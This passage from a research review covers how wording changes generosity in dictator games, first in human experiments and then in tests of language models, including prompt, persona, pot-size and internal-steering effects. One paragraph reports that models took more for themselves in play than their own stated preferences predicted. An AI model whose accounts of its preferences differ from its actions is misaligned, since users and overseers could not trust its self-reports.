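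Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that nobody gives the money away, whichever verb describes the choice, because keeping it is worth 50 − 50β cents to the dictator, which is positive for every β below 1, while giving it away is worth −50α cents, which is never positive.

"Steal" produced significantly more generosity than each of the other five verbs. "Boost" also produced significantly less than "take" and "demand". No other difference was significant at the 5 percent level, including the one between "give" and "take". With fifteen pairs of verbs to compare, however, some differences could be significant by chance. After a strict correction, only the differences between "steal" and "give" and between "steal" and "boost" remain significant. The evidence for an effect of wording is therefore clear for "steal" and much less clear for the other verbs.

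The last column of the table comes from a second study, in which 221 other people rated doing and not doing what each verb describes, from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". Capraro and Vanzo converted these ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. The moral gap is the rating of the generous option minus the rating of the selfish one. It is larger for "steal" than for "boost" because people condemn stealing more than failing to boost someone. The column shows how much each verb's gap exceeds the gap for "boost".

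The six verbs are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only once in 720 times. This is good evidence that moral judgements and choices are related, especially since the raters had made no choices they might want to justify. But each rater saw all six verbs, while each dictator saw only one, and seeing "steal" next to "take" may have increased the differences between their ratings.

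A preprint of the paper also compared the verbs two at a time. It reported, as further support, that the moral gap predicted generosity at exactly the same significance levels as the verbs did. The levels had to match, because with only two verbs the moral gap takes only two values, one for each verb, and so is equivalent to the verb as a predictor.

Two other explanations of the "steal" result don't require words to have value of their own. Dictators may infer from "steal" that the money belongs to the recipient, since the instructions said only that 50 cents were available and people can't steal their own money. Alternatively, they may infer that the experimenter would think badly of them for keeping it. "Steal" raised the average gift by about 14 percentage points compared with "take", and de Quidt and colleagues raised giving by 15 points when they openly asked dictators to give more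 as a favour. The games differ, but the similar size of the increases suggests that a signal of the experimenter's views could be strong enough to account for the effect.

### When recipients choose the words

If words change what dictators do, recipients might try to choose words that get them more money. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales gave recipients the same six descriptions of the 50-cent game and let each pick the one that a dictator would read. Recipients knew that the dictator would not learn who had chosen the wording. The experimenters then paired each recipient with a dictator from the 2019 experiment who had read the chosen verb.

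About 28 percent of the 332 recipients chose "steal", judging by the test statistic, which is significantly more than the sixth expected if they had picked at random. Only about 10 percent chose "boost", and about 10 percent chose "demand". Recipients were right to avoid "boost" but wrong to avoid "demand", which had produced about as much generosity as "take".

A recipient might pick "steal" for some other reason, so the second study asked 162 recipients who had chosen between "steal" and "boost" what they expected the dictator to do. Half of those who chose "steal" expected to get the money, compared with a quarter of those who chose "boost". The real shares were 29.5 and 5 percent, so both groups were too optimistic, but the gap between their expectations almost exactly matched the real gap.

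In the third study, with 177 people, some chose the wording as recipients and others as dictators who would then play under it. Half of the recipients chose "steal", compared with 30.5 percent of the dictators. If people had chosen the word only because they liked it, the two shares should have been about the same. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales take the difference of about 20 percentage points as a rough estimate of the share of people who choose words strategically. Some of the difference may come from dictators who picked "boost" to make keeping the money look better.

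The other half of the recipients chose "boost". In this study, 12 percent of the dictators who had chosen "boost" gave the money away, against 23 percent of those who had chosen "steal". At those rates, choosing "boost" cost a recipient between 5 and 6 cents on average, though the difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.158). Some recipients may not have expected the word to matter, and others may have disliked accusing a stranger of theft. In the last two studies, recipients who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to choose "steal", though there was no clear link in the first.

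These studies show that some people expect words to affect generosity and act on that expectation. They don't independently confirm that wording affects generosity, because the first two reused the choices of the 2019 dictators, and the dictators in the third picked their own wording.

### Names and frames that change little

Other experiments that changed the wording have mostly found no effect. Dreber, Ellingsen, Johannesson and Rand (2013) varied the name of the game or the labels on the actions in three large dictator experiments, in a laboratory and online. Neither change had an effect close to statistical significance.

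The name does change behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, which people have played as the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". Each of the two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fehr and Schmidt suggested that the name changes what players expect of each other. Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) provide some support for this, as they found that the name's effect disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move. In a dictator game, the dictator has no other player's move to predict.

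Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the prisoner’s dilemma but not in the dictator game*, tested both games in the same subject pool in Cologne. They avoided the words "give" and "take" and changed only the direction of the transfer. In the give frame, the dictator held 200 tokens and could transfer any number to the recipient. In the take frame, the recipient held the tokens and the dictator could transfer any number to himself. In both frames, the experimenters doubled whatever the recipient ended up with.

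In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was more than twice as high in the give frame, and players expected more cooperation from each other. In the dictator game, the frame made no significant difference (p = 0.699) and did not change what players expected. With 48 dictators in each frame, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as in the prisoner's dilemma.

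An earlier comparison by Suvoy (2003) also found no difference between money given and money not taken. But his dictators played both games at the same time, so they could see that the two were equivalent and may have wanted to be consistent. Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha (2017), in *Gender differences in the giving and taking variants of the dictator game*, avoided this by showing each dictator only one frame. Their 140 dictators, half of them women, each divided £10. The instructions also used neutral words, such as "transfer" for the action and "access" for holding the money.

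| Dictators | Left to recipient, give frame | Left to recipient, take frame |
|---|---|---|
| All (70 per frame) | £2.07 | £2.13 |
| Men (35 per frame) | £2.12 | £1.00 |
| Women (35 per frame) | £2.01 | £3.26 |

The overall difference was 6 pence (p = 0.583), but this average combined opposite changes, with men leaving significantly less in the take frame and women leaving significantly more. The contrast between men and women is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the take frame, men were about 39 percentage points more likely to leave the recipient nothing, and women were about 19 points more likely to split equally.

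Chowdhury and colleagues also tabulated data from two earlier studies, which offer little support for the gender pattern. In the data from Dreber and colleagues, men left $1.95 of $10 in the take frame and $2.71 in the give frame, while women left about $2.50 in both. The direction fits the pattern, but the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance. In Grossman and Eckel's data, both sexes left slightly more in the take frame, and only 17 of the dictators were women.

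Weighted by their precision, the three studies suggest that dictators leave recipients about half a percentage point less of the money in a take frame than in a give frame, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 6 points less to 5 points more. The recipients in the two earlier studies were charities, which may have reduced the effect, since even selfish people may hesitate to take from a charity.

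Swope and colleagues (2008), however, found more generosity in a take frame, as did Krupka and Weber in their bully game and Korenok and colleagues when they moved the starting money. Several more recent experiments have not reproduced the effect. Goerg and colleagues cite Cartwright and Ramalingam (2019), who found that the take frame made choices more extreme without changing the average, which fits the results of Chowdhury and colleagues. They also cite Gächter and colleagues (2017), who found that the frame changed people's views about which ways of sharing were fair but not how much they gave when peers were present.

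### Which wording effects hold up

Words that pass a moral judgement have the largest effects. The best evidence for words other than "steal" comes from the trade-off game, in which one person chooses between two divisions of money among themselves and two others. One division is equal, and the other is unequal but has a larger total. More people chose the larger total when Capraro and Rand (2018) labelled it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was labelled "more fair". Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales cite five later papers that repeated the result, although Capraro is an author of three of them. The evidence for "steal" in a dictator game is one experiment, which found a large effect but used small stakes and only two options. Capraro and Vanzo caution that the words might matter less when more money is at stake.

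Instructions can also have a large effect when they suggest whose money it is. In *Mine or ours*, Bergh and Wichardt (2022) compared three sets of standard instructions and found that the differences between them, which researchers often don't report, changed both how dictators saw the task and what they gave. Dictators gave an average of 35 percent when the instructions presented the game as a matter of generosity and 52 percent when they presented it as one of distribution. This gap of 17 percentage points is larger than most of the effects in this section, but it comes from one classroom study. The result also bears on the entitlement view, because dictators who read about distributing a sum may not think of it as theirs.

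The name of the game and the direction of a neutrally worded transfer have small average effects on giving or none. The same is probably true of the choice between the verbs "give" and "take". Goerg and colleagues describe Capraro and Vanzo as finding more generosity with "steal" or "take" than with "give" or "donate", but only the result for "steal" is statistically significant.

### Preferences that attach to descriptions

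Capraro, Halpern and Perc argue from such results that economists need a different kind of utility function. In an outcome-based theory, utility depends only on who the players are and what each is paid, so the theory must predict the same choices when the same game is described in different words. This is true whether people maximise expected utility or minimise regret, because both rules use the same payoffs. Mistakes in calculation can't explain why choices change with the wording either, since anyone can see that 50 cents is more than nothing.

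One response is to add a moral term to the utility function, as Krupka and Weber did with shared norms. Capraro and Perc (2021) use each person's own moral judgement instead:

uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(πᵢ(a)) + μᵢPᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(πᵢ(a)) is the value of the money that person i gets from act a, Pᵢ(a) is how right person i thinks the act is, and μᵢ is how much they care about acting rightly. What a person thinks is right can differ from what they believe others find appropriate. For example, a vegan may know that most people find eating steak appropriate and still choose a $10 vegan meal over a $5 steak. Capraro and Vanzo collected personal judgements of this kind, while Krupka and Weber paid raters to guess what others would say.

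Capraro, Halpern and Perc prefer a more general approach, the language-based games of Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013). The modeller chooses a language, meaning a list of statements that matter to the player. A situation is a consistent description of the world that specifies whether each statement is true, and the modeller gives each situation a utility. Ordinary game theory is the special case in which the only statements are about which move each player makes.

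In their example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. The language needs two statements, "Bob proposes" and "Alice expects a proposal", which combine into four situations. Bob gets a utility of 1 if he proposes when she doesn't expect it or doesn't propose when she does, and 0 otherwise. His utility depends on what Alice believes, although only he makes a move.

The same method can represent Ann's choice about 50 cents. Suppose, for illustration, that her language contains the statements "Ann gets the money", worth 50 to her, "Ann steals", worth −60, and "Ann refuses to give", worth −20. When the instructions use the word "steal", keeping the money is worth 50 − 60 = −10 and leaving it is worth 0, so she leaves it. When they use "give", keeping it is worth 50 − 20 = 30, so she keeps it. Her utilities and the payoffs are the same in both cases, but the wording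 changes whether keeping the money counts as stealing or as refusing to give.

A person whose giving changes with the wording may still understand the amounts of money involved. Capraro, Halpern and Perc suggest that people use a rich language to understand the world and a coarser one to value it. A shopper knows that $59.98, $59.99 and $60 are each a cent apart, but if her utility depends only on the price range, only the step to $60 matters to her. This approach can also account for effects unrelated to morality, such as doctors judging a treatment differently when they read survival rates instead of death rates. It can account for List's result too, if people see giving nothing as refusing to give in one game and as declining to take in the other.

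This breadth is also the main weakness of the approach. A modeller who is free to choose both the statements and their utilities can fit any wording effect, and can fit the absence of one by giving two descriptions the same utility. To make a prediction, the modeller has to know the utilities before seeing the choices. The experiments also do not settle whether Ann dislikes the description "stealing" itself or has learned from the word that the money is Ben's. The framework can represent either, since "the money is Ben's" can be one of its statements, but only the first would mean that words matter to her apart from the information they give.

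Capraro, Halpern and Perc suggest that sentiment analysis, the computer scoring of words as positive or negative, might supply the missing values. Capraro and Vanzo's 2019 experiment allows a small check, because they picked their verbs from a dictionary with such scores. The dictionary rates "steal" and "demand" as negative, "take" and "give" as neutral, and "donate" and "boost" as positive. On average, the negative verbs produced the most generosity and the positive ones the least, but "demand" produced no more than "take", and "donate" produced slightly more than "give". The moral ratings, which came from people who had read the instructions, correctly ordered all six verbs by the generosity they produced.

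## Whether a language model's equal split is its own or the prompt's

When a language model splits the money equally in a dictator game, the split may come from a tendency it acquired in training, which it would show under almost any description of the task. Or the split may depend on that particular prompt, in which case an equally reasonable prompt would have produced a different gift. There is good evidence for both views, some of it from the same experiments.

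### The case for a fair default

In Einwiller and colleagues' basic setup, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and the model had $10 to divide with another participant. They then tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, including litres of water and kilograms of rice. Most models centred on an equal split throughout. When models departed from it, they usually gave more than half, and Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen 2.5 regularly kept more than half. The consistency across so many different prompts suggests that the prompt alone does not determine the gift.

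Two teams also tested the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from November 2024. It gave exactly $50 of $100 in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' runs. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) instead used a prompt that favored low giving, advising dictators to give the minimum if they wanted to leave with as much money as possible. GPT-4o still gave 43 to 48 percent on average at each of five stakes.

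Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, also seems to give almost as much under a neutral prompt as under a generous one. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, it gave 46.4 percent under the neutral prompt and 49.1 percent when the prompt included the word "generous". Adding "selfish" instead lowered giving to 22.1 percent.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated the parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's formula for ten language models that anyone can download. In their version of the game, the dictator offers the recipient a share of a pot, and if the recipient refuses, the dictator keeps everything. Eight of the models offered close to half under at least one description of the game. The exceptions were Gemma 3, which always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick.

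Cook and colleagues assumed that a model chooses each possible offer with a probability that depends on the offer's utility in the formula and on a noise parameter, λ. They then looked for the values that best fit the offers. In Fehr and Schmidt's notation (Cook and colleagues swap the two letters), β is the loss from being ahead. It was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for the models that favoured equal splits, 0.17 for Maverick, and about 0.42 for people in the meta-analysis they cite. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values above 1 as implausible.

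However, the offers cannot show that β is this large. If the dictator offers a share p of the pot, utility changes at the rate 2β − 1 up to p = 0.5 and falls at the rate 1 + 2α beyond that, where α is the loss from being behind. The probability of each offer depends only on these two rates divided by λ. Two ratios can't determine three parameters, so different values of α, β and λ can fit equally well. For Phi 4 Reasoning, the published estimates are β = 1.63, α = 1.72 and λ = 0.33, but β = 1.07, α = 0.61 and λ = 0.17 predict the same offers. The data do show that β is above 0.5 for models that cluster at an equal split, whereas the average person's β is not. They don't show that models dislike inequality several times as much as people do.

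An equal split may not reflect inequality aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone who splits equally should have a β of at least 0.5, and therefore an α of at least 0.5, because the model assumes that α is at least as large as β. In an ultimatum game over $100, such a player would reject an offer of $1, because accepting it is worth 1 − 98α, which is at most −48, while rejecting it is worth 0. Yet GPT-4o, which always gave $50 in the dictator game, was willing to accept $1 in all 100 of Wang and colleagues' runs of the ultimatum game.

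### What a consistency score can show

If a model has a stable preference about other people's payoffs, its choices should be consistent with one another. Wang and colleagues tested this with sets of 25 decisions in which the model divided 100 points between itself and another agent. The value of a point to each of them changed from one decision to the next.

Suppose Ann makes two such decisions, each with 100 points to divide. In the first, a point is worth $1 to her and $2 to Ben, and she keeps 80 points, so she gets $80 and he gets $40. In the second, a point is worth $2 to her and $1 to Ben, and she keeps 20 points, so she gets $40 and he gets $80. In each decision, she could have used 80 points to produce the payoffs she chose in the other, then used the remaining 20 to make both of them richer. No fixed preference under which more money is better can explain both choices.

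The economist Sydney Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how serious such contradictions are. The index is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget and make the contradictions disappear. Ann's score is 0.80, because the division she passed up would have used only 80 percent of her points in each round. A score of 1 means that some fixed preference could explain every choice.

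In these social decisions, DeepSeek V3 scored 0.999 for consistency, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 both scored 0.994, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.968. People average between 0.860 and 0.967 in comparable experiments. By this measure, the models are at least as consistent as people, which fits the idea that they have preferences of their own.

But a high score doesn't show what the preference is, since a dictator who keeps every point in every round scores 1, and so does one who always gives away half. The model also made these choices within a single conversation, so it could see its earlier answers and repeat whatever rule it had started with. When Wang and colleagues instead put all 25 decisions in one prompt, Llama's score fell to 0.756 and Qwen's to 0.889, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek both scored 1.000.

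Wang and colleagues also assigned the models personas, such as a gender, an age or an occupation. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant effect on the consistency score. Yet when they gave the same four models the dictator game and other games, the personas significantly changed 100 of 280 results (35.7 percent). A model can therefore follow one rule throughout a conversation and a different one in the next, under a different prompt. The score measures a model's consistency under a given prompt, so it cannot show whether an equal split comes from the model or the prompt.

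### The case that the prompt decides

Einwiller and colleagues tried four system prompts that were empty or very short, and four long ones written for DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The short ones made little difference, except to Mixtral. But the DeepSeek prompt made four of the eight models markedly more generous, and the Grok prompt did the same to three. A developer's system prompt is a legitimate instruction, so this needn't be a fault, but it means how much a model gives depends partly on which company's product it is running in.

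Claude 3 Haiku barely changed how much it gave in any of the tests. Einwiller and colleagues say the same of DeepSeek V3, but they also list it among the models that became much more generous under the DeepSeek system prompt. They contradict themselves about Llama 3 in a similar way.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most erratic. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although both name the same currency. It also gave a larger share as the amount grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share.

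These results depend on each model correctly converting its own free-text answers into amounts. If Gemini sometimes swapped the amounts it kept and gave, the error would look like extraordinary generosity. A separate judge, or a person checking a sample, could show how much of the erratic giving came from this error.

The wording may also contribute to the equal split. Einwiller and colleagues print an example instruction that tells the model to "distribute" the money. Bergh and Wichardt's human dictators also gave about half when their instructions presented the game as a matter of distribution, so a model that gives half in response to this word may be behaving much as people do.

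Cook and colleagues varied the model's role. In one version, they described a dictator called Player A and asked the model to advise that player. In another, they told the model to be Player A. In a third, they wrote that a pot "must be divided between us", which made the model the dictator and the user the recipient. The table shows average offers for some of the models, calculated from the published regressions for prompts that did not ask for a reason.

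| Model | Advises Player A | Plays Player A | Divides the pot with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models in the top three rows offered about half in every role. Both Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout gave close to half when they played Player A, but advised Player A to keep nearly everything. An adviser may reasonably put its client first, though the top three models did not. A wish to please the user can't explain the Mistral Small results, because those models gave less to the user than to a stranger.

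Cook and colleagues also rewrote the game as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth $100,000 can offer a buyer any discount. The trader gets the reduced price if the buyer accepts and the full $100,000 otherwise. The arithmetic is the same as in their dictator game, but most offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to exactly zero.

The options and payoffs are the same, but the new wording describes a different social situation. Few people would think that a trader owes a bank half of the position, and raters like Krupka and Weber's would probably find it entirely appropriate to offer no discount. The drop to zero is therefore expected from a model that applies different norms to sharing and to trading. The "BTC" result is harder to justify, because no norm distinguishes the two names.

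Cook and colleagues suggest another reason why the currency version works. Several models recognised the original game from the academic literature, and the disguise seems to make them rely less on that knowledge. When Phi 4 explained an offer of 40 percent, it wrote that people commonly accept offers of around 40 to 50 percent. That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but here the dictator keeps the whole pot if the recipient refuses. The explanation may not describe what produced the answer, but it suggests that some of the equal splits come from text about the ultimatum game.

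### Ten models at five stakes

Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the same dictator prompt with pots from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees (roughly 24 cents to $2,400). They ran each model 300 times per pot, and half of those runs included a sentence saying that the model already had 493 rupees. The prompt told the models to respond as if they were human and to reply with a number only.

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
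|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.0% | 48.3% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.7% | 38.5% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4% | 47.0% | 30.9% | 44.8% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4% | 22.7% | 24.8% | 13.1% | 16.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
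| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5% | 14.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The technical identifiers that Polachek and colleagues list for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so those may be the models they tested.)

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave about half at every stake. The advice to give the minimum probably explains some of the low figures, and DeepSeek-R1 followed it almost exactly. It can't explain why gifts rose and fell as the pot grew, since every prompt contained it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain this either, because multiplying the pot by ten multiplies every utility by ten and leaves the best share the same. Cook and colleagues found that pot size made no meaningful difference, and took this as evidence that the models' preferences are consistent. That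 may be true of the models they tested, but not of language models in general.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly 50 percent in all 300 runs at 200 rupees and exactly 20 percent in all 300 runs at 2,000 rupees, so a researcher who had repeated the prompt with only one of these pots would have wrongly concluded that the model had a stable preference. At 20,000 rupees, the mean and standard error fit an even mixture of 50 percent and 20 percent answers, which could reflect the two versions of the sentence about wealth.

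Polachek and colleagues estimated how stated wealth and a reminder to act human affect offers in the ultimatum game, so their estimates do not directly measure effects on gifts. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered the offers of nine of the ten models, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5. Another version of the prompt began by asking the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating that request near the end raised Kimi's offers by about 30 percentage points and those of Claude Opus 4.1 by about 21, but lowered those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 7.

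These experiments suggest that some models split equally by default when the prompt describes a plain division between two people. GPT-4o gave close to half even when the instructions included arguments against doing so, which is hard to explain if the prompt alone determines the split. But not every model has this default, and several lose it when the prompt changes the model's role or only the size of the pot.

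### Personas and answer formats

Developers and researchers can also change a model's behaviour by telling it what kind of person to be. In an early test, the economist John Horton told models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family that they cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. The newest model chose accordingly, but the older ones did not. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, found that GPT-3.5 could match its behaviour to descriptions of altruistic or selfish people, particularly in the dictator game.

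These personas state how much the character cares about others, so it is not surprising that the gifts match. Personas that describe only a person's background are a harder test. Ma varied demographic details as well as personality, and also compared giving with taking. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, occupations significantly changed 48.3 percent of the results tested, compared with 26.3 percent for gender, age, education and ethnicity.

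Cook and colleagues found much weaker effects. They used 60 fictional biographies, with details such as age, job and home town, and collected about 25,000 offers from each model. Differences between the biographies accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but for less than 6 percent in each of the other six models they report. Gemma offered nothing without a biography and usually offered something with one, though less if the character had studied business, education or a technical subject. The other models mostly kept their usual offer and explained it in the character's voice. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, justified offering 45 percent by citing her professional values.

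The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted how often a persona made a statistically significant difference, and even a small difference can be significant. For a model that gives exactly $50 in all 100 runs, a persona that moved only about ten answers in the same direction would make a significant difference. Cook and colleagues measured how much of the variation the personas explain, which is a better guide to whether a persona changes what a model gives.

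The answer format had at least as much influence as the personas in Wang and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced open answers with a list of 21 options, 11 of 20 results changed significantly, counting four models in five decisions. In the dictator game, the options ran from $0 to $100 in steps of $5, so an equal split was still available. A human dictator's concern for the recipient should not depend on whether they write down an amount or pick one from a list, though a list may make some answers seem more normal than others. Wang and colleagues point out that a list could also resemble test questions in a model's training data, or give the model clues about what the experimenter is looking for (a demand effect).

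### Changing the model from the inside

Cook and colleagues used control vectors to change a model's internal activity without changing its prompt. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" in one and "fair and equitable agent" in the other. The control vector is a list of numbers recording the difference in the model's internal activity between the two. They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activity as it generated its answer.

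When vectors built from the currency game were applied to the ordinary dictator game, pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 could be pushed towards equal offers at extreme settings.

The study of altruism in Llama 3.1 8B used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. The researchers picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, about 0.02 percent of the total. While the prompt still described the model as generous, they set some of these features to their values under the selfish prompt. Changing the features most active in tasks with several steps of reasoning lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing those most active in quick, associative tasks lowered it by 1.0 point, and changing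 a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.6.

They then combined the features into a single vector and tried it in other games. In the trust game, where an investor sends money that a partner may or may not return, the model invested 16.4 percent of its money without the vector, 43.2 percent when the vector pushed it towards generosity, and 2.8 percent when the vector pushed it towards selfishness. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three short reasoning puzzles, so it was not simply making every number larger.

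These experiments suggest that the model has something like an internal setting for generosity, which affects its choices in several games, rather than reacting separately to the surface wording of each prompt. But the prompt can change this setting, as the words "generous" and "selfish" do, so finding it inside the model doesn't make the equal split the model's own.

### What tests of newer models suggest

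None of these dictator experiments includes a model released in 2026. Studies of newer models have looked at related choices.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choices between investments. They show that the rule a language model uses to pick its next word has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, with the language model's internal scores as utilities. If uᵢ is the score for option i and τ is the temperature, the probability of choosing i is proportional to e^(uᵢ/τ). With two options and τ = 1, the model picks the higher-scoring option about 95 percent of the time if the scores differ by 3, and about 73 percent of the time if they differ by 1.

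The models' rankings of the investments were almost perfectly consistent. But how strongly they preferred one investment to another changed when Buchanan and Foster changed an option's place in the list or added a third option that was clearly worse. They conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not, and that this instability affects choices only when two options are nearly equal. Small changes of wording might shift gifts in the same way. The reversal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 200 and 2,000 rupees looks different, because a model close to indifference would have given a mixture of answers at each pot size, and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time at each.

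Wording also affects what models judge to be fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that models, like people, approved of fewer divisions when asked whether they were "fair" instead of "acceptable". Models built for step-by-step reasoning were less affected. However, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that although reasoning made models' choices more consistent, it also made them respond more strongly when a prompt told them to feel an emotion. With reasoning switched on, a small Qwen 3 model roughly followed the odds in deciding whether to gamble, but it stopped gambling entirely when a prompt described even mild fear. Reasoning may therefore make models less sensitive to incidental changes of wording but more responsive to deliberate instructions.

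A model's answers to questions about its preferences may also be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such answers to predict what models would do in the last round of several games, when they had no future rounds to consider. In every game, the models took more for themselves than their answers predicted. The gap was especially large for the Muse and Qwen models in the public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. These models got high payoffs and left their partners with low ones, although their answers implied a more balanced outcome. If the same is true of the dictator game, a model may appear fairer when asked about a hypothetical division than when it actually plays.

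### Whether a model that keeps no money can be generous

Economists pay their subjects because a choice reveals a preference only if something the subject values depends on it. Cash works because almost everyone wants more of it. A language model has no use for the $5 it keeps, so its gift is arguably not generous, however reliably it gives. Wang and colleagues quote a model that declined to take part in an experiment because, as an AI language model, it could not accept tokens as payment.

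Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to create real stakes by paying AI agents in tokens, the units people buy to use such models. Each agent first chose its own payoff from a range, in a task that involved nobody else. The most advanced model tested chose the highest payoff in 92 percent of trials. It was also the most generous in the dictator game, where it shared about as much as people do. It gave substantially less to the human experimenter or to a charity than to other AI agents.

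In the first task, which served as a control, the model usually took the larger payoff when only its own payoff was at stake, so its gifts don't come from a failure to see that more is better. But this doesn't show that the tokens were worth anything to the model, which could not spend them or use them to run for longer. It may have chosen the highest number because text about payoffs usually leads to that choice, just as it may split equally because text about sharing leads to that.

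It is true that a model sacrifices nothing when it gives, but its gifts are still informative. Models increasingly make decisions with other people's money, as Buchanan and Foster emphasize, and then the user pays for the gift. A model that splits a user's money equally with a stranger is not being generous, but the user will want to know that it does this. The adviser version of Cook and colleagues' game is closer to this situation than the usual dictator game. In that version, OLMo 2 recommended that Player A give away about half of the pot, while Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving almost nothing, although both offered roughly half when they played Player A themselves.

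An experimenter could come closer to a real sacrifice by letting a model divide something it needs to finish a task, such as a limited number of searches or steps. Giving some away would then make the model more likely to fail at the task. This would not show that the model minds failing, but it would show whether the model still splits equally when its training gives it a reason to keep more.

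## Whether language models react to a taking option and to earned money as people do

People give much less when they can also take, and they usually keep money they earned. A language model that learned the judgements behind these choices from human writing should change its giving in the same ways. Models from 2024 transferred less when they could take, but most never took anything. There seems to be no published test with earned money.

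### Ten models with a taking option

Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, gave ten models the game that Cappelen and colleagues had used in Denmark. Each player receives the same sum, between $10 and $100, and the dictator provisionally receives that sum again. In the give game, the dictator can transfer any part of the extra money. In the take game, the dictator can also take any or all of the recipient's money. With a sum of $5, these two games would match List's baseline and Take ($5) groups.

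Each model played 10,000 rounds. For each round, Ma randomly drew the game, the sum, the temperature and a persona with an age, a sex, an education, an income, a job and a Myers–Briggs personality type. The recipient was a stranger, a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards, or a friend. In another 10,000 rounds, Ma asked each model to predict what a person with the persona's background would do. The last question in that version was how much the person "should" transfer, so some answers may be advice rather than predictions.

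The models had to report the transfer, a reason for it, and each player's final amount. Ma kept only the rounds in which the final amounts were correct. For example, if each player has $100, the dictator has another $100 and the dictator takes $20, the model must answer $220 and $80. Several models failed this check most of the time, so Ma dropped most of their rounds. The check is reasonable because a model that gets the amounts wrong may not have understood its options, and experimenters often exclude people who fail a similar test.

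| Model | Rounds kept | Average transfer, share of the extra money | Lowest transfer | Effect of the taking option when the model plays | Effect when it predicts a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 19% | $0 | Lower | Lower |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 47% | −$20 | Lower | Lower |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90% | 32% | −$23 | Lower | Lower |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83% | 20% | $0 | None | Higher |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54% | 40% | $0 | Lower | Higher |
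| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 14% | $0 | None | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 8% | −$85 | Lower | Lower |
| Phi-3 14B | 30% | 38% | −$10 | Lower | Lower |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 8% | 50% | $0 | None | Lower |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 49% | $0 | Lower | Lower |

The second, third and fourth columns pool both games and cover the rounds in which the model played. The average is the mean transfer divided by the mean sum. "None" means the effect was not statistically significant.

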